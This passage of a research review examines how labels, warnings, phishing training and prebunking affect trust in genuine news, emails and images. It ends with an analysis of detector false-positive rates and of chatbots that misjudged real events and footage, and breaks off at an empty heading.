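Adena and colleagues also report that readers who believed the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. They conclude that the belief causes the behaviour. They may be right, but they randomly assigned pictures and labels, not beliefs. Readers who already disliked the site, or had just turned down its newsletter, may have been more likely to call its picture fake. An experiment that persuaded a random half of readers that a real photograph was AI-generated would test this better.

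### Items without a label

Fact-checkers and detection software never catch every fake, so some will carry no label. According to Altay and Gilardi, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate and were more willing to share them. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect, because readers seem to assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check.

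Up to a point the assumption is sound. If a share *b* of all items is false and fact-checkers label a share *r* of the false ones, without labelling any true ones, then

P(false | no label) = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)]

When half of all items are false and fact-checkers catch and label half of those, the chance that an unlabelled item is false drops from 50% to 33%. Readers should therefore trust unlabelled items more than before, including the false ones the fact-checkers missed. They go wrong if they overestimate how many false items the fact-checkers catch. A reader who thinks the fact-checkers catch 90% will put the chance at 9% instead of 33%.

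The effect should also be much weaker where false items are rare. If 5% of items are false, labelling half of the false ones lowers the risk for the unlabelled items from 5% to 2.6%, which gives readers little reason to trust them more. Experiments in which half the headlines are false may therefore exaggerate the implied truth effect in ordinary news reading, just as they understate the harm from general suspicion.

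Readers have less reason to draw this conclusion from AI labels, because a missing label suggests only that a person wrote the item. Altay and Gilardi tested for such an effect and found none. In their first experiment, AI labels on some headlines did not significantly change ratings of the unlabelled ones, whether AI or a person had written them. In the second, ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points on the six-point scales, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11.

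The second of these results is weaker than it looks, because everyone in that experiment, including the group that saw no labels, read before the rating task that any AI-generated headline would carry a label. Both groups therefore had the same reason to think that unlabelled headlines came from people, so comparing them could not show the effect of that belief. Judging by its described procedure, the first experiment did not have this problem, so it is the better test. Its "false" labels also did not change ratings of unlabelled true headlines. This doesn't contradict Pennycook and colleagues, because the group that saw those labels had no unlabelled false headlines whose ratings could rise.

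Images may be different, because a viewer who sees AI labels on some pictures could take the unlabelled ones for real photographs. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this risk of "implied authenticity", but they showed each person only one post, so they could not measure it. Measuring it requires showing each person several items, with labels on only some of the fakes. *Deepfakes* (2024), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, did this with videos. Its treatment group saw eight deepfakes, four of them with warnings, mixed with eight real clips. With 163 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between the groups of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect of any single label on headlines or images described above.

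### Trust in news as a whole

Altay and Gilardi had expected AI labels to reduce trust in the news and in journalists, but they found no such effect in either experiment. In the first, trust after the task was similar in every group, including the one that saw wrong labels, and attitudes to AI did not change. The groups were large, so a substantial immediate loss of trust is unlikely.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about everyday use. Participants answered the same questions about trust just before and just after rating the headlines, so some may have repeated their earlier answers. They also saw at most eight AI labels over a few minutes, whereas seeing dozens a day for a year might lead people to different conclusions about the news.

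Participants also had no reason to suspect that any label was wrong. Research that Altay and Gilardi cite found that people considered true articles less credible when a label wrongly described them as inaccurate, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. People who learn that labels are often wrong, as happened when platforms mislabelled real photographs, may start to ignore correct labels too. None of these experiments tested this, because participants never discovered the errors.

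### Labelled fakes that still persuade

Any distrust that labels cause is justified only if they do their main job of stopping fakes from misleading people. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) found that they do this only partly. In three experiments, people watched a video of someone confessing to wrongdoing, then judged whether that person was guilty.

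The second experiment is the most informative because it also included a real video and a general warning. Its 275 American participants watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar to taking a bribe. In the real version, an actor delivered the confession. In the deepfake, software had put another actor's face on him. Before the video, some participants read that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video had been "identified and flagged" as one. In a control version of the real video, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

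The table gives the average answer to whether Carter was guilty, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), where 0 means "impossible to say". The control group averaged −0.29.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The warning about the particular video removed nearly two-thirds of the deepfake's influence, with the control group's answer as the baseline. But participants who had read the warning still leaned towards "guilty" because of a confession they had been told was fabricated. In all three experiments, this was true even of people who said they believed the warning.

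The general warning did almost as well on the deepfake, but it also weakened the real video, by a statistically significant 0.69 points. Participants did not become any more likely to think that the real video was fake. They seem to have grown less willing to condemn someone on the basis of a video, which a question asking only "real or fake?" would have missed. The fall was twice as large for the deepfake as for the real video, but with about 40 people per group that difference could be due to chance. (A rough calculation from the reported test statistics gives a p-value of about 0.09.)

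The bottom right-hand cell shows the effect of a wrong label. Participants who read that the genuine confession was a deepfake gave it about a third less weight than those who read no warning. They did nothing unreasonable, because whoever attached the label made the error.

A wrong label did less harm in the third experiment, where 223 British participants watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Among those given the same warning about the particular video, the average viewer of the deepfake leaned towards calling it fake (0.76 on the same kind of scale), while the average viewer of the real video leaned towards calling it genuine (−0.39). Viewers apparently weighed the label against what they saw. This deepfake came from newer software that generated the whole video, and it may have had flaws that the face swap lacked.

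The deepfake's lasting influence has more than one possible explanation. Earlier research shows that discredited information can go on affecting people who know it is false. But Carter was fictional, so some participants may have treated his confession as part of a story, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule out. A deepfake of a real person would provide more convincing evidence, but exposing participants to a false accusation against that person raises ethical problems.

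Research on politicians has found similar results. A two-country study reported in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* found that fact checks made people less likely to believe that deepfakes were real, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, but not because of the fact checks. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses someone of a crime, and found that giving viewers further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

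Labels seem to help people remember which videos were fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants watched real and fabricated statements by President Biden, each correctly labelled, and later tried to recall which were real. They did much better than people in earlier studies who had to identify deepfakes without labels. However, those studies tested detection rather than memory and used different videos and participants, so the comparison cannot show how much the labels themselves contributed. Participants who liked Biden were more likely to remember deepfakes as real.

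If labels also lead people to misremember real videos as fake, some of the distrust would appear only after the label is no longer visible. Measuring this would require a group that saw the same videos without labels, and a memory test covering both real and fake videos. The fabricated statements in the Biden study often took somewhat extreme positions, which could make them easier to remember as fake than an ordinary speech is to remember as real. Matching real and fabricated statements for content would separate the effect of the label from the effect of what Biden appeared to say.

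## Evidence from workplaces, newsrooms, platforms and public disputes

People in a survey experiment lose nothing by doubting a genuine item. But an employee who deletes a genuine email may miss a deadline, and a reader who stops trusting a newspaper may cancel a subscription. Data from workplaces, news sites and social media can show whether suspicion changes what people do when mistakes have consequences. However, most organisations that collect such data record only how people respond to fakes.

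### Phishing tests at work

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails. Half the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page explaining the clues they had missed whenever they fell for one. The other half did not. The half assigned to training clicked more often (3,593 times against 3,087) and more often took a dangerous step such as entering a password (2,730 against 2,155).

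So this training, if anything, made people less suspicious of fakes. Lain and colleagues suspect it gave them a false sense of security. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative.

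The same study also tested warnings on individual emails. A third of the employees saw a short warning above each simulated email that it looked suspicious, and another third saw a longer warning that listed the reasons. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, those with the short warning 1,427 times and those with the long one 1,289 times. The effect was very large, but the company put these warnings only on its own simulated emails. A real filter also flags some genuine emails, and the study cannot show how many of these employees would have ignored. Lain and colleagues add that some employees may have learned that the warning always meant a fake or a training exercise, and they call for tests on genuine emails that look suspicious.

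Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). They compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message. The failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about holiday policy. How recently someone had completed the hospital's annual security course made no significant difference.

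More than half of these employees' training sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were completed. Ten seconds is enough time to learn that an employer sends out fake emails, but not to learn how to read an email header. Ho and colleagues suggest that people mainly learned that phishing exists, which would make the training page little more than a general warning.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a six-week study of 4,554 employees at another company, provides some support for this. As Ho and colleagues describe the results, employees who received training did no better on later tests than those who received only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again. The training may therefore have made people more careful without making them more skilled, and that extra care should affect how they treat genuine emails too.

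None of these trials can show whether training made employees distrust genuine messages. The hospital recorded whether each employee opened the simulated email, clicked the link and finished the training, and how long they spent on it, but nothing about genuine messages. This is normal, because companies generally judge phishing training by the share of employees who click on fakes.

Measuring how training affects responses to genuine messages would not be difficult. One of the hospital's fakes imitated a notice about enrolling for staff benefits. Employers send genuine notices like that every year, and their records show who enrolled and when. With employees already assigned at random to training or no training, a researcher could check whether the trained ones respond later or less often to the real notice.

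### Genuine emails in the report logs

Many companies add a button to their email program for reporting suspicious messages, and the logs include some mistaken reports of genuine mail. Employees in the ETH Zurich study reported 7,191 real emails, not counting simulated ones. Of these, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 1,289 (18%) were malicious. Lain and colleagues put the average accuracy of reports at 68%, but this figure appears to count every report of the company's own simulated emails as correct.

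*An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that employees of a bank with about 60,000 staff reported between January 2022 and April 2023. An outside company checked each report and classified the email.

| Type of email reported | Share of all reports | Share without simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 34.8% | 45% |
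| Malicious | 26.1% | 34% |
| No direct threat, but best left alone | 13.3% | 17% |
| Not enough information to classify | 2.5% | 3% |
| The bank's own simulated phishing | 23.4% | |

Employees therefore reported slightly more harmless emails than malicious ones, but only because most email that gets past a filter is genuine. If one delivered email in 1,000 was malicious, these figures would mean that employees were about 750 times as likely to report a malicious email as a genuine one. Even if one in 100 was malicious, they would have been about 74 times as likely. The high number of wrong reports is thus not a sign of widespread paranoia.

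People also wrongly report only a small share of genuine mail. In the ETH Zurich study, about 21,000 people had the reporting button. If each received just one genuine email per working day, they reported about one in 1,800 of those emails as suspicious.

The bank's records suggest, but don't establish, that training adds to these mistakes. Employees took a compulsory online course in February 2022, and in November the bank sent simulated phishing emails to half its staff. Reports of harmless emails rose during the course, and again during and after the simulation. Reports of malicious emails did not rise after the simulation. If employees had become more willing to report emails as suspicious, reports of malicious emails should also have risen, unless employees were already reporting most of the malicious emails they noticed or fewer arrived.

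The evidence is weak in other ways too. The bank has no comparison group of untrained staff, and the data begin only about a month before the course. One genuine email accounts for a peak in reports in mid-December, shortly after the simulation. It gave employees 60 minutes to change an expired password, so reporting it was reasonable. The rise during the course is harder to dismiss, because employees reported a wider variety of harmless emails then, rather than a single mass mailing. Doing and colleagues say there is limited evidence that training increases such reports.

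Reporting a genuine email also differs from wrongly rejecting it, because the employee can get it back. At the bank, the button moved the email to the employee's bin, and the outside company then sent a verdict. If the email was genuine, the employee could retrieve it. Like the pensioner who hangs up and rings the bank, the employee replaces a hard judgement with an easy check. The drawbacks are the delay and the chance that the employee never goes back to the bin and so misses something that matters. Doing and colleagues therefore recommend sending verdicts quickly and telling employees who report a genuine email that they were right to be careful. An employee who learns only that they were wrong may stop reporting.

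Deleting or ignoring a genuine email without reporting it is the more harmful mistake, because nobody corrects the error. Neither company's log records these cases.

### A picture quiz in a German newspaper

Distrust could do some good if it drove people from unreliable sources to reliable ones. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited some website visitors and, by email, subscribers to take a short quiz. About 17,200 people took it, 94% of them subscribers.

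About half of them saw three pairs of pictures and were asked which were AI-generated. The other half saw pairs of real pictures and were asked which countries they came from. People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, and 88% right in the country quiz. The AI quiz taught no clues for spotting AI images, so it worked as a general warning that people could verify for themselves.

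Concern about disinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations. Trust fell for every outlet in the survey, on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Outlet | Trust after the country quiz | Change due to the AI quiz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
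| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

This is general distrust outside the lab, since readers lost some confidence even in the newspaper they paid for. But the losses were tiny, around 0.05 standard deviations for each outlet and 0.1 for the average of all six. Trust in X, which was already low, fell by about an eighth, while trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by less than 1%.

Campante and colleagues linked about 6,000 participants to their reading and subscription records. In the three days after the quiz, those who took the AI version visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than those who took the country version. This difference shrank over the following weeks and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day. The difference in subscriptions lasted longer, and after five months about 4.1% of the country-quiz group had cancelled, compared with about 2.9% of the AI-quiz group.

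People can trust a newspaper less and still want it more. In the model that Campante and colleagues propose, readers want accurate information and each outlet provides it with some error. AI fakes increase the error everywhere, but a careful newspaper can limit its own increase and so become more reliable relative to other sources, even though it is less reliable than before. This fits Harris's argument that viewers can rank sources even when they can no longer judge a video by looking at it.

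The AI quiz may also have brought readers back because it was more fun or made them curious about AI. But Campante and colleagues found no increase in visits to articles about AI, and the results hardly changed when they left out visits to the newspaper's own surveys. People who found the country quiz hard behaved no differently afterwards from those who found it easy, so difficulty alone probably did not bring readers back. Readers might also have been grateful to the newspaper for alerting them to the problem, which would benefit the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* but not an equally careful newspaper that had not run a quiz.

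The experiment is also a limited test of the idea that distrust moves people towards reliable sources, because nearly everyone in it had already chosen one. The extra visits came from the heaviest readers, while the lightest readers did not change their habits. The records cover only the newspaper's own pages, so it is unclear whether readers took the extra time from TikTok or from another good newspaper. Someone who gets all their news from social media has no trusted outlet to return to, so the same quiz might only make that person more doubtful.

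It is also unclear whether the fall in trust lasted. A February 2026 survey of a different, smaller sample found that the AI quiz had no significant effect on concern or on trust in any outlet. But these respondents rated their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at an average of 2.997 out of 3, so nearly all of them gave it the highest rating. Readers whose trust had fallen may have been less willing to answer.

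### Prebunking on social media

Inoculation videos have reached far more people than the games, because platforms can show them as advertisements. In February 2025, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second video to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain aged 18 to 34 (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). The video warned about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as the example. Over the following days, users who had watched at least half of the video and others who had not seen it received a one-question poll about another invented headline.

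Of the viewers who answered, 60% correctly named the technique in the headline, compared with 38% of the other group. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%. An effect lasting five months would be unusual, because most effects of short interventions fade within weeks.

The poll did not measure how users judged genuine content, however. It showed one manipulative headline and offered two answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma", so users could not answer that the headline was fine. The result also does not show that viewers could tell the two techniques apart, because the video was about fearmongering and anyone inclined to choose that answer for every headline after watching it would have been right. A second headline that used a false dilemma would have shown whether viewers did this, and an honest but alarming headline would have shown whether the video made people suspicious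 of real news. Instagram's poll feature allowed only one question with two answers, so van der Linden and colleagues could not add either headline to the same poll, although they could have sent different polls to different users.

The comparison between the groups is also imperfect. Only about 12% of the people the video reached watched enough of it to count, and they may already have been more interested in the subject. Fewer than 1% of users in each group answered the first poll. An earlier trial on YouTube did assign users at random and found gains of five to ten percentage points within a day, but it too asked people only to name a technique.

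For evidence about harm, van der Linden and colleagues cite the pooled analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which found no added scepticism. That finding may prove correct, but relying on it means the case that these campaigns are safe still rests on survey experiments.

Behaviour on a platform would be better evidence. In two campaigns on Twitter/X, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed either an inoculation video or an unrelated one at 967,640 users, then tracked their posts. They expected those who saw the inoculation video to share less from unreliable sources and engage less with negative, emotional posts. They found no meaningful change in posting or retweeting. The design could in principle also have detected whether the video made people stop sharing altogether.

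In practice the trial could not have detected much, because Twitter/X's ad matching meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted people saw a video. If everyone who saw one had cut their retweets by 10%, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75%. Roozenbeek and colleagues also show that different statistical methods and time windows could produce significant effects in opposite directions from the same data. They attribute the null result to low exposure and warn against reading meaning into such noise. For the same reasons, the trial does not prove that prebunking does no harm.

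### Real photographs with AI labels

Labels on platforms cause a different problem, because the platform can be wrong. In May 2024 Meta began to mark pictures on Facebook and Instagram as "Made with AI" when it found certain technical markers in the file. Editing programs such as Photoshop add these markers when someone uses an AI tool, even to remove a speck of dust. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on their real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a picture of a basketball game. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu if AI had only been used to edit the picture.

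Meta's software had read the markers correctly in most of these cases. The mistake was to label a picture as made by AI when the markers showed only that someone had used an AI tool on the file, which confuses how an item was produced with whether it is authentic. Wrong AI labels did little harm to headlines in Altay and Gilardi's experiments, so each wrong label probably did little harm to its picture. The larger risk is that users stop believing correct labels, and Meta has not published data that would show whether this happened.

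### The liar's dividend

In politics and in court, unlike in the cases so far, someone often gains when genuine material is wrongly rejected. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this gain the liar's dividend in 2019. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and hope enough people will believe them.

Ternovski and colleagues point out that a politician can mislead without lying, by truthfully saying that deepfakes exist and letting the audience wrongly conclude that real footage is fake. Their experiment shows why this might work, because the warning above the Romney clip contained nothing false but still made voters more likely to doubt real footage.

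*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, is the most direct test. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving politicians and then read an invented response from the politician. Some responses called the story fake and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. Others called it fake and blamed political opponents, to rally the politician's supporters. Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective among those who had seen it on video.

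This result is reassuring about recordings, and a little surprising, because worry about the liar's dividend has centred on deepfakes. But the experiments took place before AI video generators were widely available, so the result for video may no longer hold. As video becomes easier to fake, it should become more like text, which anyone has always been able to make up, and denials may then work as well against a recording as against an article.

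The denials did not reduce general trust in the media, so the liar's dividend seems to come from doubt about one story or loyalty to one politician, and does not require people to distrust everything. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues show that false denials can help politicians. But they did not vary whether participants had been warned about fakes, so they do not show that deception-awareness interventions make such denials more effective. Testing that would require warning some participants about fakes before they see a denial, then checking whether the denial works better on them than on participants who saw no warning.

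### Genuine footage that people called fake

Public disputes provide examples of such denials but do not show how common they are. When Donald Trump conceded the 2020 election in a video in January 2021, some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake. Trump had posted the video on his own account, so he had nothing to gain from the doubt. In August 2024 he claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at Detroit airport, although thousands of people had attended and many news organisations had filmed it. In September 2025 he said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated, after his press office had indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI.

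The tactic has also appeared outside the United States. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two leaked audio recordings as fabricated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged one authentic but could not determine whether the other was.

Independent witnesses and cameras could confirm the crowd in Detroit, so the claim was unlikely to persuade anyone who checked. But a leaked recording of a private conversation has no other witnesses, and even specialists may be unable to say whether it is real. A speaker can therefore deny a real recording most safely when there is no other evidence of what was said, which is also when the recording would be most valuable.

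In 2021, police in Pennsylvania mistakenly accused a woman of trying to get high-school cheerleaders thrown off their team by making a deepfake of them vaping. Ternovski and colleagues recount that forensic experts later found no sign of manipulation in the video. The arresting officer admitted that he had relied on his "naked eye". By then, news organisations around the world had reported the story as an example of the dangers of deepfakes, and this coverage could lead people to reject other genuine videos.

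The case also shows a harm that the experiments leave out. Calling a real clip fake harms nobody in a survey, but in a dispute it casts suspicion on whoever presented the clip. Here, a judgement made by eye, of a kind that people repeatedly get wrong in tests, led to a criminal accusation.

No training or warning is known to have caused any of these mistakes. The police officer may have read about deepfakes in the news, or may have believed the girls who denied vaping. Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to reject the concession. Cases like these show that people can dismiss a genuine video as fake because they want to or are careless, but they cannot show how much less often people would do so if nobody had warned them about fakes.

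### Warnings or the fakes themselves

People who trust videos and news less than they used to may be reacting to warnings or to the fakes themselves. Only the reaction to warnings is a side effect that better-designed interventions could prevent. If fakes have become more common, some loss of trust is a correct response.

AI-generated material and warnings about it are hard to separate in the field because they spread together. When Ternovski and colleagues searched five of the most popular American news sites in March 2021, they found 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes, and 62.5% of them contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "warn". Most readers had probably seen many more articles about deepfakes than actual deepfakes. But AI-generated material and warnings about it have both become far more common since then, and researchers cannot tell from a survey question about trust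 which one a respondent has in mind.

A successful fake also does not affect a viewer's trust at first, because the viewer believes it is real. In the experiment with the actor, people who saw the deepfake without a warning were no more suspicious than people who saw the genuine recording. Trust can fall only once someone learns that there was a fake, usually from a fact check, a label, a news report or a friend. Part of the harm that people attribute to fakes must therefore come through the messages meant to protect them. Withholding those messages would preserve trust only by leaving people deceived.

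Where random assignment is possible, it can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of more fakes in circulation. The German readers who took the AI quiz and those who took the country quiz had the same number of fakes around them, so the AI quiz caused the difference in their trust. The bank's logs support a similar but rougher argument. In November 2022, employees reported more harmless emails but not more malicious ones. If more attacks had made them nervous, reports of both should have risen.

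The causal effects measured this way are small, and surveys show little sign of a collapse in trust that these measurements might have missed. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covers 48 countries and regions, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the two previous years, although 58% worried about telling true from false online. People most often said they would check a doubtful story with a news source they trusted (38%), as the German subscribers seem to have done.

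The February 2026 survey by Campante and colleagues had similar results. Respondents rated their worry about disinformation at 5.4 out of 6, close to the 5.6 recorded a year earlier. They trusted the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the public broadcasters almost completely, but rated their trust in Instagram at 0.53 out of 3 and in *Bild* at 0.54, compared with 0.74 and 0.79 in 2025. Different people answered the two surveys, so this may not be a real change. If it is, readers were becoming more selective about whom they trusted rather than more distrustful of everything.

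## How AI systems should express doubt about authenticity

Many people who doubt a picture or a message now ask a chatbot about it. When the United States, Israel and Iran went to war in February 2026, X users asked Grok, the platform's built-in AI assistant, about war footage. The chatbot's answer works like a label written on the spot for one item, and it can lead people to accept a fake or reject something genuine. How such a system should word its doubt depends first on how often it is wrong.

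### Most flags are wrong when fakes are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. If 2% of 10,000 items are fake, it flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine items. So 73% of its flags are wrong, even though the detector is fairly accurate. The absence of a flag is more reliable, because only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged items are fake, or about 0.2%.

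| Share of fakes among 10,000 items | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

The same flag therefore needs different wording in different places. On a platform that scans every upload, it should say little more than "worth a look". A chatbot can use stronger wording, because people mostly send it items that already seem odd to them, and more of those will be fake. Only the companies running the chatbots could work out how many more.

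Some commercial detectors do worse than the imaginary one. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors for the company NewsGuard on 15 authentic photographs of the Iran war. They also had AI tools edit each photograph twice, once lightly (better lighting, a blurred background) and once to change its meaning, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship.

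| Detector | Real photographs flagged as AI | Lightly edited ones flagged | Heavily altered ones flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

(Hive's last result is given as both nine photographs and 73%, which would be 11.) ScamAI flagged the most real photographs but still missed more of the heavily altered ones than both AI or Not and ZeroGPT, so its extra false alarms did not come with better detection of those alterations. Fifteen photographs is a very small sample, though, and a detector that wrongly flags one real photograph in ten would get all 15 right about a fifth of the time.

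### An early experiment with AI fact checks

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, measured what such errors do to readers. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact check under each headline, written by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact checks written by people. ChatGPT's verdicts were very lopsided:

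| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

Overall, the AI fact checks did not help participants tell true headlines from false ones, even though ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines. Belief fell by 13 percentage points in the four true headlines that it labeled false, and rose by nine points in the two false headlines that it labeled as unsure. The human fact checks widened the gap between belief in true and in false headlines by 18 points, nearly all of it because belief in the true ones rose by 16 points.

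ChatGPT 3.5 is many generations old and could not search the web, so its error rates are out of date, but the readers' reactions may still apply. Readers followed the checker when it wrongly judged a true headline false, and they gained most from a checker that could confirm what was true. A system that only raises doubts cannot provide that confirmation, which matters more in ordinary use, where most items are genuine.

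### How current models judge pictures

Current models are far better at judging pictures than ChatGPT 3.5 was at judging headlines, but they differ widely in whether they tend to mistake real pictures for fakes or fakes for real ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* tested 19 models on 66 real photographs and 132 AI versions of them. The last column below applies each model's error rates to a collection in which 2% of portraits are fake.

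| Judge | Real photographs called AI | AI portraits recognised | Share of flags that would be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 87% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 1,667 adults | 14% | 85% | 89% |

Claude Fable 5 was better than any other model at telling real photographs from AI-generated portraits (d′ = 3.4), but more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong where fakes are rare. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse at telling them apart (d′ = 3.1) but had a higher threshold for calling a portrait AI-generated. It wrongly flagged 2% of real photographs, but this was a single mistake in 66, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Fable's rate of 23%, by contrast, comes from the worst of its six runs.

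Each model first saw four labelled examples, two real and two AI-generated. A model that inferred from this split that half the portraits were fake had good reason to doubt them. The verdicts also depended partly on which examples a model saw. Over six runs, nearly all with different examples, the average model changed its verdict at least once on about a quarter of the images, although some of these changes were due to randomness in the model's output.

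Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found the opposite bias, towards judging images real. They collected 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators produce a counterpart to each. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never called a real photograph fake, but they recognised only 6% of the images from the hardest generator. If half the photographs in a pile came from that generator, a verdict of "looks real" from these models would be almost worthless, because a photograph that received it would still have a 48% chance of being fake.

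The pictures, generators and instructions differed between the two studies, and any of these could explain why the models leaned towards "AI" in one and "real" in the other. A developer therefore can't measure a model's lean once and correct for it everywhere. Such measurements also become outdated as new generators appear. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six models recognised an average of only 50% of the faces made with Google's Gemini 3 as AI-generated.

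Asking a second chatbot may not help much either. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested tended to make the same mistakes, while people made different ones. The commercial detectors in the NewsGuard test, by contrast, disagreed about 35 of the 45 images, so a user who tries several won't know which to believe.

### Chatbots that denied real events

In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it a few hours later, it answered, "That didn't happen". Perplexity, a search chatbot, also denied it and added that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes the episode and disputes Wired's explanation that the models' training data ended too early. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's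 Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT's first answer was probably wrong because it hadn't searched.

Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and so apparently used less computation to answer it. If so, a filter against deception helped produce the denial. The added remark about misinformation is worse for the user than the error, because it gives them a reason to distrust any newspaper that reported the raid correctly.

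*Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by Factnameh, reports that Grok made errors about both genuine and AI-generated material during the Iran war. Grok said that footage of a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab was from Peshawar in 2014, and that photographs of the victims' graves were from Jakarta. It also told users who asked in English that an AI-generated video of falling missiles was real, and gave a different wrong answer to those who asked in Arabic.

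Tools that look for watermarks also make mistakes. Certain AI tools put an invisible mark, Google's SynthID, in the pictures and videos they produce, and users can check for it through the Gemini chatbot. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini repeated its first result for every later file in the same chat, so a user who uploaded an AI picture and then a real photograph would read that both carried the mark. Google fixed the fault in July. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

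Journalists report such cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often chatbots are wrong. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that its earlier analysis had also found chatbots repeating false claims and vouching for fake material, even after the charity had published its own fact checks. The cases do add evidence about tone to the laboratory tests, since most of these wrong answers came with no sign of doubt.

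### Standing cautions and "I cannot verify this"

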